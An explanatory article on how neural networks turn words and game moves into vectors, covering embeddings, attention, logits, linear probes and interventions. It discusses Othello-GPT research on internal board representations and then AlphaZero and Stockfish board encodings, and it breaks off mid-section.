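# How vectors represent words, moves and negation

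## How a network turns words and moves into vectors and back

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Language models are neural networks that predict the next word of a text, and modern engines for chess and Go use networks to rate positions and moves. These networks take in and produce separate items, such as words or moves, but in between they compute on vectors. A vector is an ordered list of real numbers, each of which can change by any amount, however small.

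English has no word halfway between "is" and "is not", but a network learns by small numerical adjustments, and it isn't obvious what a small adjustment from "is" towards "is not" would mean. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, likens "not" to a binary switch, but then points to "not unhappy", which does not mean "happy". So even in English itself, negation does not always work like a switch.

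### From a token to a row of numbers

Before a network computes anything, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the input into tokens. Each token comes from a fixed list and can be a word, part of a word or, in a game, a single move. A language model's list has tens of thousands of entries or more. A model of Othello needs about sixty, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Each token has an index, which is its position in the list. The index is only a label, so tokens 4000 and 4001 may have nothing in common.

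The network uses each token's index to look up a row in a table. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), the tokens of "thanks for all the" have the indices 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The network copies out the rows with those numbers, and each row is that token's embedding, the vector that stands for it. The table in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, as Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows, or about 38.6 million adjustable numbers in all. A table is enough because, as *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) notes, the set of tokens is finite.

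Why not compute on the indices directly? One could write token 5 as a list of 50,257 zeros with a single 1 in fifth place. But any two such lists are exactly as far apart as any other two, so "good" would be no closer to "great" than to "carburettor". The rows of the table can lie anywhere, and training can move them. (The network also needs to know the order of the tokens. In the simplest design it adds a further vector to each row, one for first place, one for second place and so on.)

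### Layers and attention

The row for "it" is the same in every sentence, which is a problem. Jurafsky and Martin compare "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" with the same sentence ending in "too wide". In one "it" is the chicken, in the other the road. The network therefore passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction from the current vectors and adds it on:

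new vector = old vector + correction(old vectors)

A hidden state is the vector at one position and one layer. A small language model may have 12 layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126, and each of its hidden states contains 16,384 numbers.

Attention is the part of a layer that carries information between positions. It uses the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so (1, 2)·(3, 4) = 3 + 8 = 11. The network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the hidden state at each position. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines the weight given to the second position's value, and attention returns the weighted sum of the values. The rest of the layer works on each position separately.

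The word "not" can change the hidden state at another word only through attention. In a model that processes text from left to right, it can affect only later words, because each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position. The hidden state at "food" is therefore the same in "the food was not good" as in "the food was good".

In a strict sense, the "not" survives all these additions. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different token sequences give a transformer (the standard language model design, and the one sketched here) different hidden states. They ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding two identical states, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from the hidden states. The proof requires some conditions, and GPT-2 meets all of them according to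 *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). But a difference in the tenth decimal place is enough to satisfy the guarantee, and a difference that small might not affect the model's output.

### The readout, and an example with two outputs

The readout is the computation that turns a vector into an output. A language model takes the dot product of its last hidden state with one vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each result is that token's raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the model as a single formula, in which a token's probability is proportional to exp(h·u), where h is the vector for the context and u is the vector for the token. GPT-2 uses the same table for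 u as for its input, while other models learn a separate one.

Then the program picks a token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. This choice and the lookup in the table are the only discrete steps, and the values computed between them vary continuously.

In a network with two possible outputs, A with the vector (1, 0) and B with the vector (0, 1), a hidden state of (1.0, 0.9) gives logits of 1.0 and 0.9. The probabilities are about 0.525 and 0.475, so a program that picks the most probable output picks A. The table shows what happens when the hidden state changes. It also gives the cosine similarity to the starting point, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. This is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors.

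| Hidden state | Distance moved | Cosine with start | Probability of A and B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.9) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.525, 0.475 | A |
| (1.0, 1.1) | 0.2 | 0.995 | 0.475, 0.525 | B |
| (10, 9) | 12.1 | 1.000 | 0.731, 0.269 | A |
| (101.0, 100.9) | 141.4 | 0.999 | 0.525, 0.475 | A |
| (1.0, −2.0) | 2.9 | −0.27 | 0.953, 0.047 | A |

The distance a vector moves does not determine how much the output changes. A move of 0.2 reverses the network's choice. A move sixty times as long, to (10, 9), makes the original choice more probable, and a move of 141 changes no probability. Cosine similarity does not determine the change either. The state that reverses the choice has a cosine of 0.995 with the starting state, while a state that points in an entirely different direction leaves A the most probable choice.

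The difference between the logits determines the change. For any two tokens A and B, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities equals h·(u_A − u_B). In the example, this is the first coordinate of h minus the second, so the boundary between A and B is the line where the two coordinates are equal. The starting point is 0.07 from that line. Moving along the line doesn't change the ratio of the two probabilities, however far h moves.

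### How training moves the rows

The same example shows how a network can learn an abrupt choice gradually. During training, the network predicts the next token of an existing text. The training program then computes a loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. It also computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each adjustable number rises. Gradient descent shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

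Suppose B was correct. The loss at (1.0, 0.9) is −ln(0.475), or 0.744. Its gradient with respect to the hidden state is the probability-weighted average of the token vectors minus the vector of the correct token: (0.525, 0.475) − (0, 1) = (0.525, −0.525). With a step size of 0.1, the hidden state moves to (0.9475, 0.9525). This raises the probability of B from 0.475 to 0.501, so the choice switches from A to B without needing an output halfway between them.

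If this toy network has no layers, the hidden state is the row for the input token, so the step has adjusted that row. In a real network, the calculation runs backwards through every layer to the rows of the tokens in the text, and the step shifts each number along the way by its own small amount.

The rows start out random, and random vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly always close to perpendicular. According to *Representational Capacity* (2026), training largely preserves this, with related words forming the tail of the distribution of similarities. Consistent with this, *LLaCO* (2026) compared 4,096 tokens from each of eight recent models with the rest of that model's vocabulary and found mean cosines between 0.016 and 0.030.

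*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) lists the nearest neighbours of some tokens in a version of GPT-2. The neighbours of "police" include "cops" and "NYPD", those of "56" include "57" and "58", and those of "East" include "Eastern" but also "West", so tokens can evidently be close without meaning the same thing. Lee and colleagues also found that tokens mostly have similar relative positions in models of different sizes within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, though for the larger Llama 3 models this held only for the output table. Gemma 2, a family from Google, showed much less of this similarity.

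They also conclude that the embeddings lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, but their measurements seem to give this only modest support. "Police" scores 577 on their measure of dimension, compared with 611 for random points, and some tokens score above 611. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* rejects the idea that the embeddings lie on such a surface.

### What lies between two tokens

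A researcher can skip the table and feed a network a vector that belongs to no token. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, did this with points on the straight line between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". They gave Llama 3 the question "Are ★ red?" with one of these points in place of ★. As the point moved from apples to bananas, the answer changed smoothly from yes to no, and the model treated every point on the line as a fruit.

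Llama 3 and several other models answered "green" when asked for the most common colour of the fruit at points in the middle between "apple" and "banana". Marro and colleagues interpret this as knowledge of a fruit between the two. But apples and bananas can both be green, so "green" may just be the answer that remains once the evidence for red and for yellow has weakened.

They also found a way to feed in a fraction of a word, by reducing a token's weight in the attention sum. With four copies of "apple" in the input, the models' count dropped from four to three, two and then one as the weight fell.

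Other work finds the change far less smooth. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They replaced the last word's hidden state after the first layer with a mixture of the hidden states from the two prompts. They then shifted the mixture in small steps from one prompt's state to the other's and measured how far the final vector moved. For this pair, the final vector hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. For near-synonymous prompts ("a cloud of mist", "a cloud of dust"), it moved at an even rate. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was steeper in larger models and after longer training, and almost absent in untrained models. The models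 were small, with at most 7 billion adjustable numbers, and Gemma did not follow the pattern.

Boleda describes how continuous arithmetic can produce something close to a switch. Networks contain non-linear functions, and one of the simplest, the sigmoid, turns 0 into 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.62, but 5 into 0.993 and 6 into 0.998. Its output changes noticeably with the input near zero but hardly at all further out.

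By contrast, *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) found no sharp threshold when it moved hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B from their original values towards imperfect reconstructions of them. A quarter of the way along, the model's top token was still the original one in 73.4% of cases, and this share continued to fall gradually. This may not contradict Janiak and colleagues, because a percentage over many cases can fall gradually even if the top token changes abruptly in each case. The direction of movement also differed, because a reconstruction error need not point towards any other prompt.

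### Directions, probes and interventions

Direction may be a better guide than distance. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reviews, networks encode high-level concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. If a direction is a fixed vector of length 1, its dot product with a hidden state measures how far the state lies along that direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a hidden state as lying along thousands of directions at once, to different degrees, so a state for the Matterhorn could score high on "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak" together.

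One way to find a concept's direction is to subtract one word's vector from another's. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the familiar example that the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis* uses a stricter definition from Kiho Park and colleagues, in which a vector is a concept's direction if adding a positive multiple of it to the context vector raises the probability that the concept holds in the output.

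The readout helps explain why training would produce directions, because the log-ratio of two tokens' probabilities is a dot product with the hidden state. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) show in a simplified mathematical model that next-token prediction with softmax, together with the solutions that gradient descent tends to favour, promotes linear encoding. They confirmed some of the predictions in Llama 2. The hypothesis that networks encode properties as directions remains unproven, and it leaves open whether any given property, including negation, has its own direction.

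Researchers use a linear probe to test whether a property of the input, such as whether it is in French or English, can be read from a network's hidden states with a weighted sum. They collect hidden states from many inputs, label each input, and train a simple classifier. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, adds a constant and turns the result into a probability. If it does well on inputs outside its training data, a weighted sum is enough to read the property.

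A probe can detect a property that the network doesn't use. Suppose the two-output example has a third coordinate, so that A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0) and the hidden state is (1.0, 0.9, 5). If the hidden state's third coordinate is 5 for French and −5 for English, a probe will identify the language without error. But changing that coordinate will never change the output, because both token vectors have a zero there.

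To learn what a hidden state causes, researchers have to change it or switch off a component during a run and watch the output. Janiak and colleagues took the first approach when they swapped in mixed hidden states. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment that used the second, cruder approach. It set to zero the output of attention heads (the parallel units within attention) that continue repeated sequences, and the models became much worse at learning from examples in their prompt.

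A third method adds a multiple of a chosen direction, called a steering vector, to the hidden state. Lee and colleagues took steering vectors from small Llama 3 models, converted them with a linear map between the models' output tables, and used them to steer a larger model. Sometimes a very small change is enough. Boleda cites a translation network in which altering one number in the vector for "supported" changed the French verb from past to present tense.

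Probes and interventions can disagree in real models for the same reason as in the toy one. *ParaGeo* (2026), a study of a speech model, explains this as a point of principle rather than a measured result. The effect of a small change is roughly the change multiplied by the output's sensitivity, or slope, in that direction, and the data used to find a direction need not reveal that sensitivity. Researchers may therefore decode a direction but get a weak or unintended effect when they push along it.

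## Othello-GPT: a board recovered from a list of moves

Researchers who probe a language model rarely have a complete record of the situation a text describes. A board game avoids this problem because a short program can compute the exact position after any list of moves. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello to test whether a network that reads only moves would learn to encode the board.

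Two people play Othello on an 8-by-8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre. On each turn, a player places a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs are trapped in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs, then turns the trapped discs over. If black opens with E3, for example, the white disc on E4 lies between E3 and a black disc on E5, so it turns black. A move that traps nothing is illegal, and a player with no legal move passes.

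### Training on moves alone

Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games, each written as a list of moves such as "E3, D3, ...". It has 8 layers, a vocabulary of 60 moves and hidden states of 512 numbers. The input doesn't indicate that B4 is next to C4, which player made which move, or that there is a board at all. A program generated the games by picking legal moves at random, so the network could learn which moves are legal but not strategy. The researchers also trained a version on about 140,000 championship games.

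The network's most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of positions after training on random games and 5.17% after training on championship games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorized games can't explain this accuracy, because Li and colleagues trained another version without games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and it still made illegal predictions in only 0.02% of positions on move lists it had never seen.

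To predict legal moves reliably, a network needs information that depends on the colours of the discs, and a disc can change colour many times in a game. So the researchers trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty from a hidden state. Linear probes did poorly, with error rates between 20.4% and 23.1% depending on the layer, compared with 26.7% to 28.9% for an untrained network. A non-linear probe, a small network with one intermediate layer, got the error down to 1.7%.

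A non-linear probe can do some computing of its own, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the probe, rather than the model, may have worked out the board. The control experiment partly addresses this. The same kind of probe had error rates of 25% to 26% on the untrained network, so it evidently couldn't reconstruct the board from just any encoding of the moves.

Since even an accurate probe may detect information that the network doesn't use, Li and colleagues also intervened. For each position, they adjusted the hidden state by gradient descent until the probe's output for one chosen disc changed to the other colour. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers partly restored the old board. Then they compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move it included and each legal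 one it left out. The average was 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 when they left the hidden state alone. On 1,000 positions that legal play can never reach, the average was 0.06, against 2.59. This result is hard to explain if the network has only stored common sequences, since no game in its training contained such a position.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. This change raised the accuracy of the same kind of linear probe on the same network from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own Othello model in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* and got almost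 identical figures.

The labels matter because a linear probe may be able to tell my discs from yours but not black discs from white. Suppose the hidden state has a coordinate x that is 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for a disc that is yours, and a coordinate t that is 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. Then the disc is black when x·t = 1 and white when x·t = −1. A linear probe can add multiples of x and t, but it can't multiply one by the other, so if all four combinations are equally common, neither coordinate helps it predict the colour. A non-linear probe can predict the colour by computing the product.

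The linear probes' low accuracy fits this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty in Li and colleagues' data, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right about 76% of the time. After the first layer, the linear probes for black and white scored between 74% and 80% in all three studies.

A probe could score highly even if the hidden states held no information about which discs were turned over, because much of a board is predictable from where the discs were placed. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this on the original network by measuring how well a board on which no disc ever changes colour predicts the true board. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 0.99, closing 92% of the gap between that prediction and a perfect score, so the hidden states do reflect the turning over of discs.

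The labels "mine" and "yours" swap between black and white at every move. The table tracks the four central discs as black opens with E3 and white replies with D3.

| Square | Start, black to move | After E3, white to move | After D3, black to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, mine | black, yours | white, yours |
| D5 | white, yours | white, mine | white, yours |
| E4 | white, yours | black, yours | black, mine |
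| E5 | black, mine | black, yours | black, mine |

The disc on E5 stays black throughout, yet its label changes with every turn. A disc that a move turns over keeps its label, as E4 does after the first move and D4 after the second, because its colour and the player to move have both changed and the two reversals cancel. Every other disc on the board switches between "mine" and "yours" each time anyone moves. Later in the game that means dozens of reversals at once. If reversing a two-way label were hard for a network that computes on vectors, Othello-GPT would be in trouble at every move, and it isn't. (The probes do become somewhat less accurate towards the end of a game.)

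### How the labels reverse

The design of a transformer seems to prevent the network from taking the board from the previous turn and swapping the labels. A comment under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on the Alignment Forum, explains why. At any layer, attention can only reach what earlier positions had computed by the layer before. If the network completes its board at about layer 5, the current position can't use the previous turn's finished board until layer 6, which is too late to help build the current board.

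The network instead appears to compute the labels afresh at each position, from the point of view of whoever moves next. Nanda et al. and Hazineh et al. both found attention heads that attend only to every other move. Such a head attends to white's moves at one position and black's at the next. In Hazineh et al.'s model, nearly every head in the third and fourth layers did this. A disc's label therefore reverses because the network has changed which moves count as "my" moves, so it doesn't need a step that converts a vector for "mine" into one for "yours".

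A pass breaks the alternation of turns, because the same player then moves twice in a row and the move list doesn't show it. *How High Is 0.6?* found that the network's predicted move was legal in 99.94% of positions overall and in 98.67% after a pass. The network makes more mistakes after a pass, but they are still rare, so it can't be relying on alternation alone.

Nanda and colleagues also changed a single disc in the model's internal board from "yours" to "mine" by adding a multiple of that square's "mine" direction to the hidden state at every layer. This reduced the average number of errors in the predicted moves from 2.72 to 0.10, so adding one vector worked as well as the repeated gradient steps of the earlier study. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, and reduced the average from 2.73 errors to 0.02.

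The network also has a direction for "this disc has just turned over". Subtracting it for a disc that the last move had turned over cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. The network thus encodes the reversal of a disc separately from the disc's resulting state, though the weaker effect suggests that the later layers also use other information.

Changing the encoded board does not work in every model or at every layer. Hazineh and colleagues trained a single-layer model that predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of a larger model. But when they changed the encoded board, the model's predictions did not change to match. In their 8-layer model, changes to the last two layers also had no effect, even though the probe was most accurate there. They suggest that the network finishes computing the board in its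 middle layers and has already used it before the last two.

### Parts and wholes

A board position combines each of the 64 squares with a label, so "D3 is mine and E3 is yours" has the same parts as "D3 is yours and E3 is mine". In 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" that neural networks fail to explain combinations of this kind. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they called this systematicity.

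They explained this by arguing that thoughts have parts, as sentences have words. The thought that John loves Mary and the thought that Mary loves John contain the same symbols in different positions, and mental processes operate on the symbols according to their positions. A network that uses one unit for each whole thought has nothing to connect the two, so it could easily have one without the other. They argued that a network that did contain symbols with parts would only be a new way of building a symbol system, and the explanation would still lie in the symbols. On this view, "not" is another symbol, and the thought that the food was not good consists of the thought that the food was good with that symbol added.

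Paul Smolensky's answer, which he published in 1990, was a recipe for putting structured combinations into vectors. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, apply it to Othello. Each square s gets a vector r_s, and each label gets a vector f. The board is the sum, over all squares, of the square's vector times the vector of the label that the square currently has:

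B = Σ_s r_s ⊗ f_y(s)

Here y(s) is the label at square s. The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and puts the results in a matrix, or table of numbers.

Two squares are enough to see it work. Let D3 be (1, 0) and E3 be (0, 1). For the labels, let "empty" be (−1, 0), "mine" be (1, 1) and "yours" be (1, −1), so that the first number separates empty from occupied and the second separates mine from yours. If D3 is mine and E3 is empty, then

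(1, 0) ⊗ (1, 1) = [1 1; 0 0]

(0, 1) ⊗ (−1, 0) = [0 0; −1 0]

B = [1 1; −1 0]

where a semicolon starts a new row. To read D3, multiply its vector into the matrix, which gives the first row, (1, 1), and take the dot product with each label. The results are 2 for "mine", 0 for "yours" and −1 for "empty", so the answer is "mine". For E3 the row is (−1, 0), and the scores are −1, −1 and 1, so the answer is "empty".

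If the two squares exchange labels, the matrix changes to [−1 0; 1 1]. Simply adding the four vectors would have given the same total both times, just as "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same bag of words.

When the turn passes to the other player, D3 becomes "yours", E3 stays empty, and the matrix becomes [1 −1; −1 0]. Only the second column has changed sign. On a board of any size, apart from any discs that the move adds or turns over, this change switches every disc between "mine" and "yours" and leaves every empty square as it was. Meaning can therefore be reversed without reversing the entire vector. Changing the sign of the whole matrix would instead turn an empty square into (1, 0), which is occupied but belongs to neither player.

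The squares' vectors don't strictly have to be perpendicular. If E3's vector were (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), the two squares would interfere, and the scores for E3 would be 0.2 for "mine", −1.0 for "yours" and 0.4 for "empty". The correct answer, "empty", would still score highest, but only by 0.2.

In a 1990 reply, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the parts of a tensor product aren't really present in the sum. One can compute the parts from the sum, but they argued that only something actually present can cause anything, so the parts can't explain systematic thought the way symbols can. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether a part counts as present if one can recover and replace it.

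### One factored probe and 192 directions

Nanda and colleagues' linear probe has a separate direction for each label at each square, for a total of 64 × 3 = 192 directions, each with 512 numbers. Nothing in the probe connects "mine" at D3 with "mine" at E3. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg replaced it with a probe that has Smolensky's structure. A linear map turns the hidden state into a matrix B, which they call a binding matrix. The score for a label at a square is r_s · (B f), the same product as in the example.

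In the main version of the factored probe, each square vector has 52 entries and each label vector has 2. The probe therefore needs 56,582 numbers (64 × 52 for the squares, 3 × 2 for the labels and 52 × 2 × 512 for the map), compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. Both probes are about 99% accurate. The factored probe also yields 192 directions, one for each combination of square and label, and these point almost the same way as the directions the researchers had trained separately.

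Lee and colleagues point out that a factored probe with 64 entries for each square vector would only be the linear probe rearranged. The smaller versions therefore reveal more about the network. When a standard method compressed the 192 directions to the same total of numbers as the smaller factored probe, it reached only 85% accuracy, and it needed about 1.5 times as many numbers to reach 99%. Factoring the directions into squares and labels therefore does more than reduce how many numbers the probe uses.

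High accuracy alone proves little. Lee and colleagues made artificial hidden states by adding random vectors, one for each square and its label, and a factored probe trained on these was also 99% accurate. The arrangement of the square vectors is better evidence. In the probe trained on Othello-GPT, about 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounted for 54% of the variation in similarity, compared with 24% in the probe trained on artificial states and 3% in a probe trained on boards with random labels. So the network's hidden states seem to contain some information about the board's layout, although no one had given the network a board.

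As in the worked example, the main axis of the label vectors separates empty from occupied squares, and the other separates mine from yours. Two numbers would be enough in any case, because only the differences between the three scores affect the probabilities. But the axes could have pointed in other directions, and with this arrangement a change of turn affects only the mine/yours axis.

To test whether this structure affects the network's moves, Lee and colleagues took 1,000 positions and replaced the product for a single disc in the sum with the product for a different label. They translated the difference back into a change in the hidden state and let the network continue. The average number of wrong moves was near zero, even when they changed several discs together. But adding the ordinary linear directions worked about as well, so these results aren't evidence for the factored account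 over a plain list of 192 directions. The researchers also tried ten strengths for each change in each position, which probably makes both methods look better than they are.

Lee and colleagues show that one can describe Othello-GPT's 192 directions as products of square vectors and label vectors, but they don't claim that the network performs this multiplication. The description meets part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because the same "mine" vector serves at every square, and the earlier test on impossible positions suggests that the network can handle combinations of discs that were absent from its training data.

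Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted an architecture that guarantees systematicity. That requirement is harder to meet, because models trained on Othello become systematic only with enough data. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game from scratch. Between 36% and 74% of the predicted moves were illegal after training on 2,000 random games, but fewer than 0.1% were after training on the full set of millions.

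### One board or many local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that the network probably has no single general procedure for tracking the board, although a probe that reads the whole board can suggest otherwise. Its evidence comes from neurons, the units in the part of each layer that processes each position in the move list separately. Each neuron computes one number from the hidden state and adds its own vector, scaled by that number, to the state.

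One neuron roughly follows this rule: if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is often right, but the neuron also fires when B4 or C4 is really "mine", and later layers have to correct the mistake. Other neurons seem to respond to the number of moves so far, which helps because corners and edges are seldom legal early in the game.

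The same lopsided detail appears when the network turns a board into moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make some move legal, such as a line of the opponent's discs that ends in one of the player's own. Individual neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. A programmer would write one rule for legal moves and apply it everywhere, but Othello-GPT appears to have many separate detectors, each tied to its own part of the board. The best guess in the interim report is that the network uses a bag of local rules, though the report does not rule out a compact general procedure alongside them.

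Singh, Wen and colleagues turned this into a systematic search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a chain of up to four yes-or-no questions such as "Is E2 theirs?", to predict the neuron's activity. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

They then switched off the neurons that, according to the trees, detect one pattern. On the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the probability of the matching move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases, compared with 7.9% when a different pattern made the same move legal. This is good evidence that the neurons do what the trees describe. But in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so the network has other ways of arriving at it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge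 this and mention 2025 work by Maar that identified circuits for flipping discs. Those circuits operate across the whole board and don't fit short rules.

Local rules and an encoded board may be compatible. Singh and colleagues' decision trees test the state of squares, so the neurons that pick out legal moves seem to take a board as their input. The commenter on the interim report goes further and doubts that a transformer of this size could compute the board much differently. A general module for flipping discs would need as input which discs belong to the current player. That depends on earlier flips, and the network can't feed its own finished results back in, so it has to work from estimates that are probably right and refine them over a few layers.

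The single-board account has most trouble at the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often computes the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the right board. Few empty squares are left by then, and most of them are legal, so cruder cues may be enough. Yet changing the encoded board still changed the moves in these positions, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the network still uses the board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) reasonably concludes that a network can have an internal model of the board and still depend on "brittle heuristics", in which case the internal model explains only part of the network's behaviour.

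Training data matters here too. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested whether Othello models treat move lists alike when they lead to the same position and differently when they lead to different ones. The model trained on random games did well, and it continued to play near-perfect games when forced off its usual path. The model trained on championship games failed as soon as it was forced off its path, although 95% of its predictions are legal in ordinary play.

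Yuan and Søgaard present their seven models as stronger evidence for an encoded board than any probe. They found that a linear map can closely align one model's hidden states with another's. Interventions seem to be better evidence than this alignment, some of which may come from the models' shared output rather than a shared board. Yuan and Søgaard took the hidden states from the last layer, and all the models had learned to predict the same moves.

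### From Othello to language

Othello-GPT is a fairly clean existence proof that a network trained only to predict discrete tokens can encode a situation the tokens never describe, and can keep track of it while repeatedly reversing its labels. The mistake with black and white is also relevant to the search for negation inside language models. The board was encoded linearly all along, but the probes missed it because the researchers had chosen a property that made sense to them. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions in this way. A failed search for a "not" direction might mean that there is none, or only that the researchers picked the wrong pair of labels.

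This reversal is much simpler than negation in language, however. No Othello token means "not". The reversal happens at every move, applies to the whole board, and follows a fixed alternation that a few attention heads can track. In English, "not" appears only in some sentences, and a reader has to work out how much of the sentence it covers. English also has no agreed equivalent of the board's 64 squares on which to record the result.

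*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) adds that Othello's world is tiny and that millions of games cover the relations between its squares thoroughly, whereas text covers real-world relations only in patches. Othello-GPT is also large for its task. It has 25 million adjustable numbers, and the interim report on its local rules notes that a model of the same size can learn chess, so Othello-GPT may have room to store many special cases that a language model would have to compress. Competence also doesn't obviously carry over from language to Othello, since several of Yuan and Søgaard's models did worse at Othello if they had first learned language.

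*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) found that networks can place situations close together when they permit the same next actions, so that confusing them does little harm. Two Othello boards that look very different to a player might therefore have similar hidden states if the same moves are legal on both. The paper also found that a network can use a faithful map and still behave as if the map were incoherent.

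Othello-GPT's task also limits how much any reversal can affect its output. In Li and colleagues' test positions, turning over one disc changed the legality of fewer than three moves on average. The network trained on random games has no output for who is winning, so a disc that decides the game is no more important to its task than one that doesn't affect the result.

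## Chess and Go: small changes to a position that reverse the result

Engines, the strongest chess and Go programs, have to judge who is winning, which Othello-GPT never had to do. In both games, shifting one piece by a single space can turn a winning position into one that isn't.

### How AlphaZero encodes boards and moves

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its chess input as a stack of 8-by-8 grids, or planes. One plane has a 1 on each square where the player to move has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else. Five more planes do the same for that player's other kinds of piece, six cover the opponent's pieces, and two count repetitions of the position. The input includes these 14 planes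 for each of the last eight positions, plus seven for facts such as castling rights, which makes 8 × 14 + 7 = 119 planes, or 7,616 numbers.

The planes sort pieces into "mine" and "yours", the same division Othello-GPT learned during training. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that the program also turns the board around when Black is to move, so the player to move always plays up the board.

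The network has two outputs. The first is a probability for every possible move, in a stack of 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 entries. The 8-by-8 part gives the square the piece leaves, and the 73 planes give the ways it can move:

- 56 planes for straight and diagonal moves (eight directions, one to seven squares)
- 8 planes for knight moves
- 9 planes for pawns that promote to a knight, bishop or rook

For example, the pawn move from e2 to e4 is the entry for e2 in the plane for "two squares north". The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest. Silver and colleagues also tried a flat list of moves, which trained slightly more slowly but gave almost the same final result, so this layout doesn't seem essential.

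The second output is the value, a number v between −1 (a loss for the player to move) and 1 (a win), with 0 for a draw. Training reduces (z − v)², where z is the actual result of the game. If half of a group of similar-looking positions are draws and half are losses, and the network can't distinguish the two, it minimizes the average error by outputting −0.5 for all of them, although the correct value is always either 0 or −1.

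### A move as a subtraction and an addition

Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, uses a smaller kind of network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) explains the original version, whose input is two lists of 41,024 zeros and ones, one list for each king. Each entry stands for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and my pawn is on e2". A list has 641 entries for each of the 64 squares the king can be on. Of these, 640 pair one of ten kinds of piece with one of 64 squares, and one is unused.

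Each entry has its own vector of 256 weights, much as each token has its own embedding. The first layer adds up the vectors for all the entries that are 1, plus a constant vector. With a full board this means adding 30 vectors, one for each piece other than the kings. But when a pawn moves from e2 to e4, only two entries in each list change, so the engine can update the previous total:

new vector = old vector − w(pawn on e2) + w(pawn on e4)

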